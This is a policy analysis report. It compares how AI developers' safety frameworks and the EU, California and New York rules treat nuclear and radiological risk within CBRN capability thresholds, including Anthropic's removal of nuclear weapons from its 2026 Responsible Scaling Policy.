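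Secrecy was part of the difficulty. Anthropic said that restrictions on access to information limited its understanding of state bioweapons programmes and of what would help them. OpenAI made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, but Anthropic at the time kept its threshold and promised to invest more in studying the threat. Secrecy therefore does not force a company to remove a threshold, although the working definition that Anthropic kept covered only biology.

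Anthropic did address nuclear risk through a separate testing partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the partnership, so it is hard to judge from the policy how the partnership relates to the CBRN thresholds.

### What changed in 2026

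Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the CBRN thresholds with two for chemical and biological weapons. The words "nuclear" and "radiological" do not appear in the document. "CBRN" appears only in the change log, in entries about the 2025 versions.

The threshold for known weapons kept most of the CBRN-3 wording, including the reference to people with undergraduate degrees. Anthropic changed "CBRN weapons" to "chemical and/or biological weapons" and added that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for novel weapons, which replaced CBRN-4, concerned damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Its example of an attacker was a moderately resourced team with expert support, whereas CBRN-4 had specified a state programme.

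Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May, in version 3.3 of its policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to novel chemical and biological weapons. The model would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs to design and deploy an agent that would otherwise have required one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This definition would not suit nuclear weapons, even if Anthropic wanted to include them, because such a team's main barrier to building one would be getting fissile material.

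| Date | Document | Weapons covered | Nuclear and radiological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | All four | Merged |
| March and May 2025 | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 | All four, with a biological definition of CBRN-4 | Merged |
| December 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework | All four | Merged |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Chemical and biological | Omitted |
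| May 2026 | Version 3.3 | Chemical and biological, with a new threshold for novel weapons | Omitted |
| July 2026 | Version 3.4 | Chemical and biological | Omitted |

Version 3.0 could still cover nuclear weapons through one threshold, which applies to models that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. One of Anthropic's four examples of such fields is "weapons development," so a model that could do the work of a nuclear weapons laboratory would seem to qualify.

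The threshold might not cover nuclear risk in practice. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations will focus on AI research for now, because AI systems are probably strongest there and progress is easier to assess. Its working test in version 3.4 asks whether models could replace the company's own research staff, or whether AI progress has sped up dramatically. CBRN-4 has the same weakness, because its general wording could include nuclear weapons but its working definition could not.

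According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary by hugobowne, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, also uses the new labels. It calls the two thresholds "CB-1" and "CB-2", for chemical and biological. Anthropic thought that the model had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons.

### Why did Anthropic drop them?

In the change log, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement for its reasoning. Anthropic does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons in the announcement or in the change-log entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4, although it explains much smaller edits in those entries. Williams and Freund also found no explanation in the new policy. They guessed that Anthropic might now think these risks are unlikely to result in catastrophic harm.

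Anthropic did explain the rewrite as a whole. It argued that the danger from AI depends on all the leading developers, so if it stopped work to add safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore separated the steps it will take regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. It also withdrew its commitment not to train or release models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This explains why many of the promises became weaker, but not why it dropped two kinds of weapon, since Anthropic could have recommended nuclear safeguards to the industry without promising anything itself.

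Another passage comes closer to giving a reason. Anthropic wrote that it wants the policy to stay focused on its most important measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it will address other legal requirements in separate documents. A footnote defines catastrophic risk as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is a much higher bar than OpenAI's for severe harm.

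A dirty bomb is clearly not severe enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, but a nuclear weapon is harder to rule out. One bomb in a city would kill far fewer people than COVID-19 did, though it might well destabilise the world. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons also requires only serious potential for catastrophic damage, which a nuclear weapon has on any ordinary reading. Severity alone is therefore a poor explanation for leaving nuclear weapons out. A better one is that AI is unlikely to make the difference, which would fit the new emphasis on expertise as the main barrier. Both explanations are inferences, because Anthropic does not give its reasons in these documents.

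The probability argument is also weaker for states that already have fissile material. CBRN-4 was supposed to cover state programmes, but the 2026 weapons thresholds no longer name them. Anthropic also moved its most relevant security goal, Security Level 4, into the recommendations for industry. This standard from the research institute RAND would protect a model against theft by states. Anthropic now promises only to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover states that target the company specifically.

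Commentators paid little attention to the removal. Williams and Freund's long analysis, which is mostly about the commitment to pause, has two sentences on it. Version 3.0 requires regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz, who accepted OpenAI's demotion of nuclear risk, listed the subjects of the August 2026 report as autonomy, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. He thought it odd to leave out cyberattacks, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

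### The framework for California

In December 2025, two months before the rewrite, Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in response to California's SB 53. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the law's definition of that risk includes expert-level help in making or releasing any of the four kinds of CBRN weapon. Anthropic describes its framework as covering cyberattacks, all four CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, with tiers for rating a model's abilities in each. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) also listed nuclear risks among the framework's subjects.

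Anthropic still refers to this framework, and cited it in the February announcement as its way of meeting legal requirements. The framework covers nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's voluntary policy does not name them among the dangers the company considers most serious.

Anthropic has not opposed the wider legal definition. In a June 2026 proposal for regulating advanced AI, it recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's (Anthropic, 2026). This suggests that the company sees help with nuclear weapons as a proper subject for the law, even if its own policy no longer prioritizes that risk.

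The two documents are easy to confuse. A reader who saw the words "radiological, and nuclear" in the compliance framework could reasonably assume that Anthropic had kept its old threshold, and one who read only version 3.4 could conclude that the company no longer addressed nuclear and radiological risk.

### Can a merged label hide a missing threshold?

Anthropic's CBRN thresholds appeared to treat nuclear and biological weapons alike, but the detailed definitions and the evidence behind its decisions concerned biological weapons. If Anthropic had published a separate nuclear threshold, it would have had to say what counts as dangerous nuclear help, and readers would have seen at once if it could not.

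OpenAI's 2025 framework is clearer because it has a separate entry for nuclear risk, which states that the risk has no binding threshold and gives at least a partial reason. Anthropic's combined threshold looked stronger but turned out to be easier to remove. The company changed "CBRN" to "chemical and/or biological" while rewriting its entire framework, and most of the debate was about other things.

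The merged threshold still had some value. If a test had shown that a model could seriously help someone make a radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic would have had to apply ASL-3 regardless of the biological results. It would also have had to tell the US government that the model needed stronger protection. The general wording covered unforeseen dangers that a narrow and precise threshold might have missed. Since February 2026 the policy has had no equivalent rule for nuclear weapons.

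Anthropic could reply that the change did not reduce users' protection. Williams and Freund, who criticized much of the rewrite, agree that it did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic's leading models already have ASL-3 protection because of biological risk, so a nuclear threshold at the same level would add little to their security against theft. Anthropic also has a classifier for nuclear conversations, developed with the NNSA. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company can pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it.

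These are good reasons to doubt that the risk to the public rose in February 2026, but they do not replace the commitment, because Anthropic could end its nuclear work without breaking the policy. OpenAI's Research Category at least requires OpenAI to keep studying the subject, which the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require of Anthropic.

Anthropic could bring nuclear risk back into its assessments without rewriting the policy again. Its Risk Reports must cover the threats in the policy "at a minimum", so the company can add others. Each report must also state the criteria Anthropic uses to choose the threats it assesses.

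## How does Google DeepMind cover nuclear risk?

Google DeepMind covers nuclear and radiological risk under a single CBRN threshold. It added this threshold, its first to cover nuclear risk, in February 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI moved the same risks to a research category. Of the three companies, it is now the only one whose main safety framework has a threshold that names nuclear weapons, though Anthropic's compliance framework for California also covers them. But DeepMind's threshold concerns attackers with limited resources, who are the least able to build a nuclear weapon.

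### From biosecurity to CBRN

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Each level described the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. The two biosecurity levels covered models that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat and models that could help an expert, meaning someone with a PhD or more, develop a new one.

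Google DeepMind's 2024 framework mentioned chemical, radiological and nuclear risks only in a list of future work. Google DeepMind called them "potential candidates for inclusion" and wrote that its evaluations already covered powerful capabilities in each area, though it had not yet set a nuclear threshold. OpenAI had a nuclear threshold at the time but no nuclear task among its sample tests.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced the two biological levels with a single CBRN level. A model reached this level if it significantly helped a "low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (methods with both peaceful and harmful uses), making the actor much more able to cause a mass casualty event. Version 2.0 dropped the separate level for experts and based the definition on an attacker's resources instead of training. This matters for nuclear weapons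 because resources are the main obstacle to building one.

The new level was still mostly about biology. Google DeepMind's one example of how a model might help cause mass casualties was a self-replicating agent, which would have to be biological.

Google DeepMind gave no specific reason for adding nuclear risk. It said it chose CBRN, cyberattacks and machine learning research because early research suggested that these were the areas where future models were most likely to cause severe harm. The announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), listed new security recommendations, a more consistent procedure for safeguards and an approach to deceptive AI as the key changes. It did not mention the move from biosecurity to CBRN. The most likely explanation is that Google DeepMind was working through its 2024 list and adopting the category that OpenAI and Anthropic already used,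 but that is an inference.

### The current wording

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the self-replicating agent and the references to scientific protocols and mass casualties. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance.

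Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. This version keeps the 2025 definition, under which a model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain reference scenarios, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind measures the uplift against a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline like OpenAI's.

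| Version | CBRN thresholds | Recommended security | Nuclear and radiological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Two levels, both biological | None specified for each level | Named as candidates, no threshold |
| 2.0, February 2025 | One level: help for low-resourced actors to cause mass casualties | RAND Security Level 2 | Merged |
| 3.0, September 2025 | One level: uplift for low to medium resourced actors at severe scale | Security Level 2 | Merged |
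| 3.1, April 2026 | The same level, plus a lower one for significant but not severe harm | Security Level 2+ for the higher level, none for the lower | Merged |

The current definition fits nuclear weapons better than the February 2025 one, but it is vague. Google DeepMind does not list the reference scenarios in the framework, so readers cannot tell whether any involves a nuclear weapon. It also does not quantify "severe", whereas OpenAI does.

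The phrase "expected harm" is ambiguous in a way that matters especially for nuclear weapons. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people and a model raised the chance of one by one in a million, the additional expected harm would be 0.1 deaths. If "severe scale" refers to the expected harm, this model is far below the threshold, since adding even 1,000 expected deaths would require raising the chance of an attack by one in a hundred. If "severe scale" refers to the attack itself, the model may already have crossed the threshold, because it has made a severe attack slightly more likely. The framework does not specify which reading is right, so the threshold could be almost irrelevant to nuclear weapons or very sensitive to them.

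Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the whole domain as "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information risks", which suggests that the company is mainly concerned with what a model can tell people.

### State weapons programmes

A state nuclear programme may fall outside the threshold altogether, because any group with its own fissile material and the industry to use it has considerable resources. However, Google DeepMind does not define "low to medium resourced" in its glossary, which leaves some room for interpretation. Anthropic's former CBRN-4 threshold described some state programmes as moderately resourced, and a poor country with a small programme might count as a medium-resourced actor under Google DeepMind's wording too, though a wealthy one presumably would not.

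The security recommendation has the same gap. Google DeepMind reasons that some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, so the theft or leak of a model's weights could be highly damaging. It adds that the attackers who would gain the most uplift are unlikely to be a substantial threat at the level of "OC3", a RAND category that covers criminal syndicates and insiders.

That reasoning is plausible for biological weapons, where the main worry is a small group that lacks expertise. It works less well for nuclear weapons, because states are both the most likely to benefit from nuclear advice and the most capable of theft.

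In discussing cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that was very good at hacking, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage, so the cost of higher security is probably not justified. It makes no comparable argument about states and CBRN weapons. The cyber argument would not apply to nuclear weapons, because a city cannot be protected from a bomb the way software can be patched against an attack.

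In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised its recommendation for the CBRN level from Security Level 2 to "Security Level 2+", its own addition to RAND's scale. The extra measures are meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Examples include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks, round-the-clock incident response and red-teaming that imitates advanced hacking groups. Some of these measures would also make theft harder for a state. Google DeepMind hardly changed its written rationale when it raised the level, and the rationale justifies stopping at Level 2+ better than it justifies the increase.

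Google DeepMind does not argue, though it could, that a model would add little to a state programme that already has specialists. It may add a threshold for state programmes, since its current critical capability level (CCL) is numbered 1 and the February 2025 version of its framework anticipated "higher CCLs within existing domains".

### Radiological attacks and the lower level

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a "material risk" of attacks on that scale. According to the newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was the only version published without a press release. Google DeepMind instead added a short passage to the September 2025 announcement by Flynn and colleagues, explaining that the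 new levels would help it spot "less extreme risks sooner".

Neither document links the lower level to radiological weapons, but a dirty bomb seems to fit it well. Sandia's estimate of the harm from a large one is below OpenAI's minimum for severe harm. If Google DeepMind had decided under version 3.0 that an attack of that size was not severe, no threshold would have covered it. Under version 3.1, a model that gave real help with such an attack should reach one of the two levels, whether or not the company considers the harm severe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy currently have no threshold that would do this.

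The practical effect could still be small, because a crude device takes so little expertise that a model might never create the "material risk" that the definition requires. Google DeepMind may have had chemical attacks or small biological ones in mind. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, pointed out that the change log refers to CBRN "TCLs" in the plural, although the framework defines only one. This may be a slip, or the company may have considered several.

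The lower level adds little for nuclear weapons themselves because it is defined by the size of the harm, and a nuclear explosion in a city would be severe on any ordinary definition. A model would not reach the lower level just because it gave someone part of the help needed for a nuclear weapon.

### What the thresholds trigger

Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. It assesses later versions only if they are materially more capable. The main tests are "early warning evaluations", which measure how close a model is to a threshold in the scenarios the company has identified.

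Each Critical Capability Level has an alert threshold slightly below it. These thresholds are the part of the framework most likely to identify a model that is improving at nuclear subjects but is not yet dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company must analyse the risk and draw up a response plan, which will usually mean applying safeguards. If it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to reset the threshold.

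A model that reaches either CBRN level needs safeguards aimed at the dangerous capability, such as monitoring, account bans and fixes for jailbreaks. Google DeepMind then carries out a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. For the higher level, it must also write a safety case showing that the severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the result before the company releases the model.

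Two factors in the residual risk assessment could lead to weaker nuclear safeguards. The first is the historical record of misuse, because Google DeepMind writes that safeguards may not need to be as strong if there have been few attempts. No terrorist group has detonated a nuclear weapon, so the record will look reassuring until the first attack. The second is what competitors have released. If another company's public model has reached the same level with weaker protection, Google DeepMind may judge that its own release adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, which has a similar exception, Google DeepMind does not have to announce this judgment publicly.

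A model with the higher CBRN capability should have Security Level 2+, but Google DeepMind can continue without it if it considers its security otherwise adequate, or if it believes the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The safeguards against misuse apply only to releases outside Google. The company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

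Earlier versions of Google DeepMind's framework were more explicit about stopping deployment or development. In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the warning stage before safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or introduce additional protocols. In February 2025 it said only that its response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.1 has no such statement, although a model with unacceptable risk still cannot be released.

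Version 3.1 also does not specify what happens when the CBRN evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's 2025 rule, which treated a model with inconclusive evidence as having crossed the threshold, would be useful for nuclear capabilities. Inconclusive results are a current problem for Google. Mowshowitz wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of Google's newest model, that the summary of the frontier safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds".

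Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework does not name those authorities and has no separate procedure for nuclear information.

### Since version 3.1

Version 3.1 appears to be the latest version of Google DeepMind's framework. It is the last one on the company's list of versions, and Rijo reported on 23 September 2026 that it was still the newest. In version 3.0, the company promised to update the framework at least once a year. It now promises only to review it that often, so a year could pass without any change to the text.

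Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows the same structure. Its table of contents lists one CBRN chapter with separate assessments for the critical and tracked levels, and a section on independent external testing, but no separate heading for nuclear or radiological risk.

*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian news article citing Quartz, reported that Google was moving 90 specialists from DeepMind to Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy unit, by early September. Their work includes assessing Google's models for CBRN risks. Several members of the team worried about losing independence and access to DeepMind's developers, which is a reasonable concern because the framework relies so heavily on internal judgement. Helen King, who leads the team, said that its work would not change and that it would keep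 its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind.

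## What do other developers do, and what do the laws require?

Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Google DeepMind group nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones. Meta and OpenAI name nuclear and radiological weapons but set no threshold for them. The rules in the European Union and California also treat the four kinds of weapon as one group, and California's law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. Neither set of rules clearly requires developers to set a threshold for AI help with nuclear weapons.

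### Which developers publish frameworks?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At the end of 2025 it listed twelve developers. Besides the companies above, they were Anthropic, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. None of the twelve is Chinese, but this is weak evidence about what Chinese companies do in private, because a developer can test for weapons knowledge without publishing its rules.

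The Frontier Model Forum, a body that several of the large developers set up, published its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* in June 2025. The report described an "emerging" consensus that frameworks should include CBRN threats. OpenAI had stopped tracking the nuclear and radiological half of that group two months earlier, so companies could agree on the CBRN label while disagreeing about what it committed them to.

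### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same title, covers a model's ability to give "significant capability uplift" to anyone trying to develop and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Microsoft rates each model low, medium, high or critical. It must use safeguards to bring a high or critical model down to medium before release, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot.

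Microsoft's rating depends on who the model helps and what they are making. A model is high-risk if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with a general science education who is making a known threat, or to an expert with a PhD who is making a novel one. Some help for an expert making a known threat rates only medium, and Microsoft can release a medium-risk model under its ordinary rules. These levels leave out the most realistic nuclear case, a government employing experts to build its first bomb, which is a known threat. Strong help for such a programme fits none of the levels exactly, and the closest is medium.

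Microsoft first tests its models' general abilities, such as scientific and mathematical reasoning, and examines weapons capabilities only if a model does well enough. This is sensible for nuclear subjects, since a model that is poor at physics is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker. Its choice of baseline is more questionable. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools available now, including models that anyone can download, whereas OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. As downloadable models improve at nuclear subjects, the uplift that Microsoft attributes to a new model could shrink even if the help it gives stays the same.

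Amazon's February 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework has a single CBRN threshold. A model reaches it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable someone without expertise to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Amazon will not release such a model to the public without adequate safeguards.

The word "reliably" in Amazon's definition sets a very high bar for nuclear weapons. Instruction alone cannot supply fissile material, so hardly any model could meet the definition for these weapons, however extensive its nuclear knowledge. Microsoft's critical level is more sensitive because a model only has to "significantly" lower the barriers for a low-skilled person, and expertise is one of those barriers, even if it is not the main one. Although both companies have merged thresholds, the same nuclear test result could cross Microsoft's but not Amazon's.

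xAI, which makes Grok, merged the risks more loosely. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) warned that advanced models without safeguards could lower the barrier to entry for people seeking "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" weapons, and put cyber weapons in the same sentence. xAI wrote its next document, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), in December 2025 to comply with California's law. It covers malicious use and loss of control, including catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and that definition takes in nuclear and radiological weapons.

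xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, sorts the behaviour of models into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. xAI's example of a dual-use capability is offensive hacking, and nuclear knowledge would fit there too. A framework built around behaviours has less need for a list of weapons, though it also makes it harder to see which weapons a company tests for.

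None of the three companies explains why it treats the four kinds of weapon together. Microsoft says only that internal and external experts advised it on its list of risks.

### Meta

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, did not mention nuclear weapons. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published on 7 April 2026, sets thresholds for cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It lists radiological and nuclear risks separately, as "emerging" outcomes that Meta thinks are worth investigating but cannot yet evaluate well enough to include with the others.

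Meta wrote that access to materials is "a strong bottleneck to nuclear risk, rather than access to expert-level information". It called the area nascent and said it would keep talking to threat modelling experts about "whether and how" to run evaluations.

Meta relied on the physical difficulty of building a bomb, whereas OpenAI had relied mostly on secrecy. Anyone can check Meta's argument against what physicists know about fissile material, and it is a good argument when the people trying to build the bomb are a small group.

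Meta's argument that scarce materials are the bottleneck is weaker for other attackers. Meta takes states into account in its threat modelling, and its biological scenarios include well-resourced groups that can procure what they need. A state with its own fissile material does not face this bottleneck. In the same update, Meta also lowered its general standard from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Because materials are scarce, a model could not be the only thing a group lacks to build a bomb, but it could still contribute substantially for a country that has the materials.

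The argument also does little for radiological weapons, whose materials are easier to get, and Meta gave no reason specific to them.

Meta gave far more attention to the other emerging risk on its list, physical autonomy, which concerns AI that controls drones or machinery. It supplied a sample catastrophe, a sample scenario and a possible first test in which a model directs a simulated drone to land on a particular piece of furniture. The nuclear entry is one paragraph with no scenario or test. This may be partly because Meta expects to need help, since it noted that threat modelling for some catastrophic risks will "necessarily" involve government officials with specialist knowledge.

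OpenAI and Meta seem to have influenced each other. Four of OpenAI's five criteria match Meta's (plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable), and OpenAI has acknowledged drawing partly on Meta's list. OpenAI added "measurable", the criterion that nuclear risk most clearly fails. A year later, Meta described its emerging risks as needing further research and threat modelling "before they can be rigorously measured", almost exactly as OpenAI had described its Research Categories. The two developers' positions are similar partly because they share criteria, so their agreement is not strong independent evidence that the position is right.

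The change has not yet visibly affected Meta's releases. The abstract of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a model released in April 2026, lists results for the three domains with thresholds, which do not include nuclear and radiological risk, and concludes that the remaining risk was acceptable.

| Developer | Document | Treatment | Threshold that would apply to nuclear help |
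|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | Merged | High and critical levels, based on the user's skill and the novelty of the threat |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Merged | Enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Merged in its wording | Grouped with other weapons of mass destruction |
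| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Separate and demoted | None |

### The European Union, California and New York

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

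METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example policy that METR based mainly on this chapter, describes the CBRN risk as "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". OpenAI uses the same phrase and extends it to the design, acquisition, release and use of "related weapons or materials". The definition is broad enough to cover a model that helped someone obtain a radioactive source, and perhaps one whose advice led to an accident like the one in Goiânia. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The AI Act instead refers to significant effects on matters such as public health and safety.

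The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start enforcing them in August 2026. Meta declined to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice when it came out, so the company has to show by other means that it meets these duties.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by giving expert-level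 help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Help that repeats information already available elsewhere does not count.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also covers CBRN weapons. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold at either 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later rewrote much of it to resemble California's law, so the final threshold is probably close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Microsoft already assesses every model covered by any of the three laws.

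| Rules | Nuclear and radiological coverage | Minimum harm | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | No number | In force; the Code is voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Harm through CBRN weapons | Probably close to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

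### How OpenAI merges and demotes the same risk

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 follows the law in listing CBRN as one risk category. Its thresholds follow OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework and are written for chemical and biological weapons, so the document includes nuclear risk in the category but gives it less weight in the thresholds.

OpenAI divides CBRN capabilities into three tiers. Tier 1 covers models that are little more useful than a search engine, or that give experts only minor help. A model reaches Tier 2 when it can help a novice create "known biological or chemical threats". Tier 3 is for models that could help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" or produce a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. The phrase "threat vector" might include a new kind of radiological attack, but OpenAI's only comparison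 is to a biological agent.

If tests showed that a model could give a novice serious help with a nuclear or radiological weapon, the model would be too capable for Tier 1, and Tier 2 would not apply because it does not cover those weapons. OpenAI could still refuse to release the model, because the company promises to make a "holistic judgment" of the evidence and not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. But its staff would have to decide without a tier to guide them, even though OpenAI says it has a tier system for CBRN.

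OpenAI explains the gap with the same reasons it gave in 2025, secrecy and physical barriers. It adds that it prioritizes biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe. These reasons come from a voluntary policy that let OpenAI choose which risks to track, but it now uses them in a document about legal duties, and the law had already made part of that choice.

### Does this meet the law?

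OpenAI's published approach to nuclear risk, which is to keep researching and to consult national security officials, probably complies with California's law. The statute requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and it permits several tiers, but it does not require a threshold for each kind of weapon. A critic could answer that "assess and mitigate" means more than planning to assess, since the law explicitly names nuclear weapons. The statute also lets companies withhold details for national security reasons, so OpenAI may be doing more than it has published.

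California's law makes developers follow the frameworks they publish, so OpenAI's promise to research nuclear risk now has a legal force it lacked in the Preparedness Framework. But the promise is so general that OpenAI could hardly break it without abandoning the subject altogether. The law also gives companies a reason to write cautiously, since a precise nuclear threshold would expose OpenAI to more legal risk than a plan to study the problem. Anthropic took on more of that risk, because the tiers in its compliance framework for California cover all four kinds of weapon.

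The European Code is more demanding. It calls for signatories to set measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If CBRN counts as one risk, OpenAI has done this. But its tiers cannot detect nuclear or radiological help, so a regulator could reasonably object that they do not measure the risk as the Code defines it. The Commission does not appear to have said publicly which reading it prefers.

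OpenAI must reassess its framework at least once a year, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the framework for European purposes. OpenAI must also publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days, so readers should get an explanation if it adds a nuclear tier or drops the nuclear paragraph. Anthropic did not explain why it removed nuclear weapons from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

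### A dirty bomb under two definitions

Sandia's large dirty bomb scenario falls short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, but it would cause 30 times California's minimum for both deaths and damage. The smaller bomb would cause 16 times the minimum number of deaths.

Four people died and 28 suffered burns in the Goiânia accident, so it would not have reached California's threshold of 50 casualties, though the cost of demolition and clean-up would count separately. OpenAI's summary of the threshold mentions only "fatalities", while the statute also counts serious injuries. This difference matters more for radiological attacks than for most others, because radiation can injure many people without killing them.

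The two definitions also count different losses. California's covers property damage or loss, while the Preparedness Framework's covers economic damage of any kind, which would include the business a city loses when people are afraid to return. At CREATE's rough ratio of 15 to 1, an attack with $15 billion in immediate damage would cause another $225 billion in losses and could qualify as severe even under OpenAI's stricter definition. Because the ratio is so uncertain, the estimate shows only that the stricter definition does not rule out every dirty bomb.

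The most plausible reason for leaving radiological weapons out of the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories was that their harm would not be severe enough. That reason does not hold under the legal definition, and OpenAI's other reasons are about nuclear weapons. The *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore gives no reason for lacking a radiological tier.

A developer could reasonably conclude that radiological attacks are harmful enough to count but that AI adds too little to them to need a special threshold. California's law applies only if the model materially contributes to the harm through expert-level help, and a crude dirty bomb requires little expertise. The developer would have to test how much AI adds, but this should be easier than the equivalent nuclear test because less of the relevant knowledge is secret.

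### A federal law?

Congress could still replace this patchwork. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a week in June 2026 when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules.

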